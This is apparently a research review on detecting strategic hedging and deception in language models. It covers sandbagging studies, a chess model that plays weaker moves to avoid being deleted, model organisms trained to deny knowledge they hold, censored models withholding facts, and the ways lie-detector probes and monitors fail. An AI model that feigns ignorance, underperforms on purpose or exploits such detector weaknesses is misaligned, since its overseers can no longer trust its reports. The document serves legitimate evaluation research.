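Hedging in models can be compared with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Some cases are harder to classify. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be manipulating its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. Finding out would require testing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical. Telling a strategic hedge from a habitual one takes the same kind of experiment.

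Prompts that induce deception create further doubt about whether the model is really deceiving anyone. In one scenario from *The MASK Benchmark*, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. A model told to play an analyst who can't predict defaults might likewise be honestly unsure while it plays the part.

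Smith and colleagues also point out that speaking and acting are hard to distinguish in chatbots. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what they say. If a model states a 50% chance of default in one conversation and sets a loan rate that implies 95% in another, both outputs are text, and it isn't obvious which one reflects what the model believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that software agents, which take real actions, may provide clearer cases.

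This objection is weaker against tests that compare many choices, as Smolin and Wilder's did. It remains serious for labelling, because inferring a belief from behaviour requires knowing the goal. People can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but Smith and colleagues point out that there is no comparable list of likely goals for a language model.

### Models told or pressured to hide what they know

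The easiest substitute for a known case is a model that has been told to fail. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used maths problems in two versions, one on a harmless topic and one on a harmful topic. The researchers used a system prompt to tell models to answer harmful questions with deliberate errors. If a model solved the harmless version but got the harmful one wrong, they counted the error as deliberate.

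They then tried a linear probe trained on simple factual statements that models had made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. It separated deliberately wrong answers from right ones with an F1 score of 96% for QwQ-32B, 80% for Nemotron-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B, but only 8% and 14% for the two smallest Qwen models. These scores come from the best layer for each model, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Shifting QwQ's activations along the probe's direction could lower the rate of deliberate errors to 5% or raise it to 96%, which is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour.

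The design establishes what a model can do on each problem, and both groups of answers concern harmful topics, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. But the comparison included no honest mistakes, so a probe that detected wrong answers of any kind would also have scored well. A test for hedging has to separate strategic hedges from honest ones, and neither kind need contain an error.

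*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, often using pressure instead of a direct instruction. In one setting, a chess-playing model learned that it would be shut down and deleted if its rating rose above 1,200, and then chose a weaker move. The threat makes this case closer to strategic hedging than obeying an instruction would be, although the model plays a bad move instead of professing doubt.

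The labels were unreliable, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case. If a quarter of the cases labelled strategic were not strategic, a perfect test would appear to have a recall of 75%.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting deliberate underperformance. Training on false claims of being unable to draw ASCII art did transfer to the chess setting, where the models also pretended to lack an ability. A general lie detector is therefore unlikely to work well for finding strategic hedges, but one trained on feigned ignorance may do better.

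### Models trained to deny what they know

The closest case to a false "I don't know" comes from the UK AI Security Institute. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some assume that the user is a woman (or a man) and tailor their answers accordingly, but when asked, they say they have no information about the user's gender.

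To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected replies from the original model, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the original on the edited replies without the system prompt. They kept only test replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where a verb's ending can depend on the speaker's gender. Organisms built from the older Qwen model used the trained gender in 60% of these cases, and those built from the newer one did so in 78%.

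Cooney and colleagues also asked the model organisms about the user's age and hair colour, which they really didn't know. This gave the researchers both true and false claims of ignorance from the same model in the same form, which a test for hedging needs.

They compared several detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on all the organisms. One probe used the model's activations during the reply, and another used its activations as it answered the question "did you lie?" A third detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified as honest, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

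| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was near chance, which suggests that the threshold was badly placed. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, and that threshold may not suit questions about hidden knowledge. When they corrected how an earlier study had set the threshold for this kind of probe, the probe's recall at 1% false positives fell from 96% to 73.2%. A tester should therefore set the threshold on honest hedges rather than on ordinary chat.

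A judge model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had chosen the replies by looking for the belief in that same reasoning, which favours the judge. This problem is hard to avoid, because proving that an organism believes something is a kind of lie detection. Such a collection contains only lies that some method can already find, so it would leave out the perfect imitator described in the sceptical view.

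The organism also lacks a strategic motive, because it denies knowing the user's gender only as its training examples did, not to avoid a penalty. Its misreport therefore looks more like a habit than a strategy. A closer match would be a model trained to state a 50% probability of default only when it sees a notice of a consistency check, with its loan rates for other companies as evidence of its real estimates. Even then, Smith and colleagues could object that the model had only learned to react to the notice by reflex.

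Models trained to underperform raise similar difficulties. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of testers could not reliably tell them from benign models.

### Censored models as a natural test bed

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied existing open models from Chinese developers rather than training models for the purpose. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often refuse, deflect or give false answers. They sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge that their training suppresses.

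The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, sampled five answers to each from Qwen3-32B, and selected 100 questions that it answered with low factual accuracy. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, supplied more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. An answer counted as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the relevant facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They left out answers that met neither definition.

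The simplest detector, which had a censored model judge its own answer as though another model had written it, did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements nearly matched this for the smaller of the two Qwen models but did worse for the larger one. Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies was less reliable, and the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

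There is also good evidence of withheld knowledge. The smaller model normally revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers per question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%.

These models resemble an unprompted hedger in that commercial training taught them to avoid certain answers before researchers studied them. This makes them useful for trying methods of recovering a withheld answer, but less useful for checking a test of why a model hedges. The labels record how accurate and complete an answer is, so a vague answer counts as untruthful whether the model withheld the facts or never learned them. The researchers also preferred questions that drew both true and false answers over questions the models always refused, although a refusal is closer to a hedge than a false statement is. A model that checks its own answer for false claims will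 find none in "it is hard to say". Trained censorship may also be a habit that doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking.

### A detector that learned to recognise the model

A set of correctly labelled examples can still give misleading error rates if the strategic and honest examples differ in some other way. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes that classify a model's text as deceptive or honest, with the aim of detecting deliberate underperformance. Recall was 89% when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest examples came from the same model.

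The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. They could distinguish one model's honest text from another's, even though neither was deceptive. Lin and colleagues found a related fault in monitoring by a trusted model, which largely treated wrong answers as suspicious. Its suspicion scores had a correlation of −0.66 with the correctness of the answer.

They recommend testing detectors on pairs from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking that a detector finds no difference between two sets of honest answers. For hedges, this means taking the strategic and honest examples from one model and matching them for accuracy when the model is forced to answer. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising hard questions. Suitable controls aren't always available. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned,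 could not confirm that its method detected deliberate underperformance, partly because it had no benign models built on the same Llama model for comparison.

Lin and colleagues had more success with cross-context consistency, which had a recall of 67% at a false positive rate of 5%. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes the reasoning behind the method. A model that lacks an ability should fail in the same way when a question is reworded, while one that pretends to lack it has to decide each time where to hold back and may do so inconsistently. The method needs neither labelled examples nor access to activations.

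This check may not transfer well to hedging. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a similar one to judge whether answers are credible, assuming that well-supported answers stay stable when the context changes. By that reasoning, unstable answers can come from honest ignorance. A model that puts the chance of default at 50% might answer "default" to one wording of the question and "survival" to another, and so seem to be pretending. A strategic hedger that always replied "hard to say" would look consistent.

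*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar weakness in another test, which looks for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine models, the test caught models that underperformed on selected questions but largely missed those that underperformed on everything. The figures of 67% and 5% therefore illustrate what a hedging test might achieve rather than estimate it.

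### What a flag is worth

Let *b* be the share of hedges that are strategic, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged hedge is strategic is

*rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

Suppose 20 of 1,000 hedges are strategic. With a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 5%, the test flags about 13 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so a flagged hedge is strategic about 21% of the time. If 200 of the 1,000 are strategic, the test flags 134 of them and 40 of the others, so a flagged hedge is strategic about 77% of the time.

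Nobody has measured *b*. It is probably low in ordinary use, where most wrong answers aren't hedged, but it could be much higher after training that penalizes contradictions. If *b* is 2%, a flag is reason to examine a hedge more closely, but not enough to call it strategic.

The result also depends heavily on *f*, which is hard to measure with few examples. If a test flags 5 of 100 honest hedges, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. With *b* at 2%, the chance that a flagged hedge is strategic could then range from 11% to 45%.

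A test for misreported confidence may flag habitual hedges more often than honest ones, which would add false alarms. Suppose 300 of the 980 non-strategic hedges are habitual, and the test flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest. It then raises 94 false alarms instead of 49, and only 12% of the hedges it flags are strategic. The tester therefore needs known examples of habitual hedges as well as honest ones.

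### When a second test helps

A second test is most useful if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Suppose each test has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the tester acts only on hedges that both flag. The table shows how the result changes as their errors overlap more. The middle columns give the share of the first test's flagged hedges that the second also flags.

| Overlap in errors | Strategic hedges flagged again | Other hedges flagged again | Chance of strategic if *b* = 2% | Chance of strategic if *b* = 20% |
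|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 5% | 79% | 98% |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 35% | 87% |
| Heavy | 90% | 80% | 24% | 79% |

When 2% of hedges are strategic and the two tests don't overlap, a second flag raises the chance that a hedge is strategic from 21% to 79%. With heavy overlap, it raises the chance only to 24%, although each test has the same error rates as before. Requiring flags from both independent tests would catch only 45% of the strategic hedges. Acting on a flag from either test would catch 89%, but it would also flag nearly 10% of the other hedges.

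Tests that rely on the same evidence are likely to share errors, so agreement between them adds little. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, the probe agreed closely with a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, but the probe also took its readings across that reasoning, as well as the final answer. In the same study, probes gave no meaningful signal for models whose reasoning didn't reflect what they were doing. Two similarly worded notices about a consistency check would also be likely to share errors.

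A probe and an experiment that varies the check are less likely to fail in the same way. The probe might pick up a prominent topic instead of confidence, while the experiment might measure a reaction to wording instead of to the check. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* pairs its test for unusual patterns with a measure of overall ability, which can detect the uniform underperformance that the first test tends to miss.

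A tester can measure part of the overlap by running both tests on the same honest hedges. These are easier to collect than strategic ones, because the tester can ask about things the model can't know, as Cooney and colleagues did with the user's hair colour. With 500 honest hedges and a 5% false positive rate, the first test would flag about 25. An independent second test would flag one or two of those 25, while a second test that overlaps heavily with the first would flag about 20. The tester would still need known strategic hedges to learn how many both tests miss.
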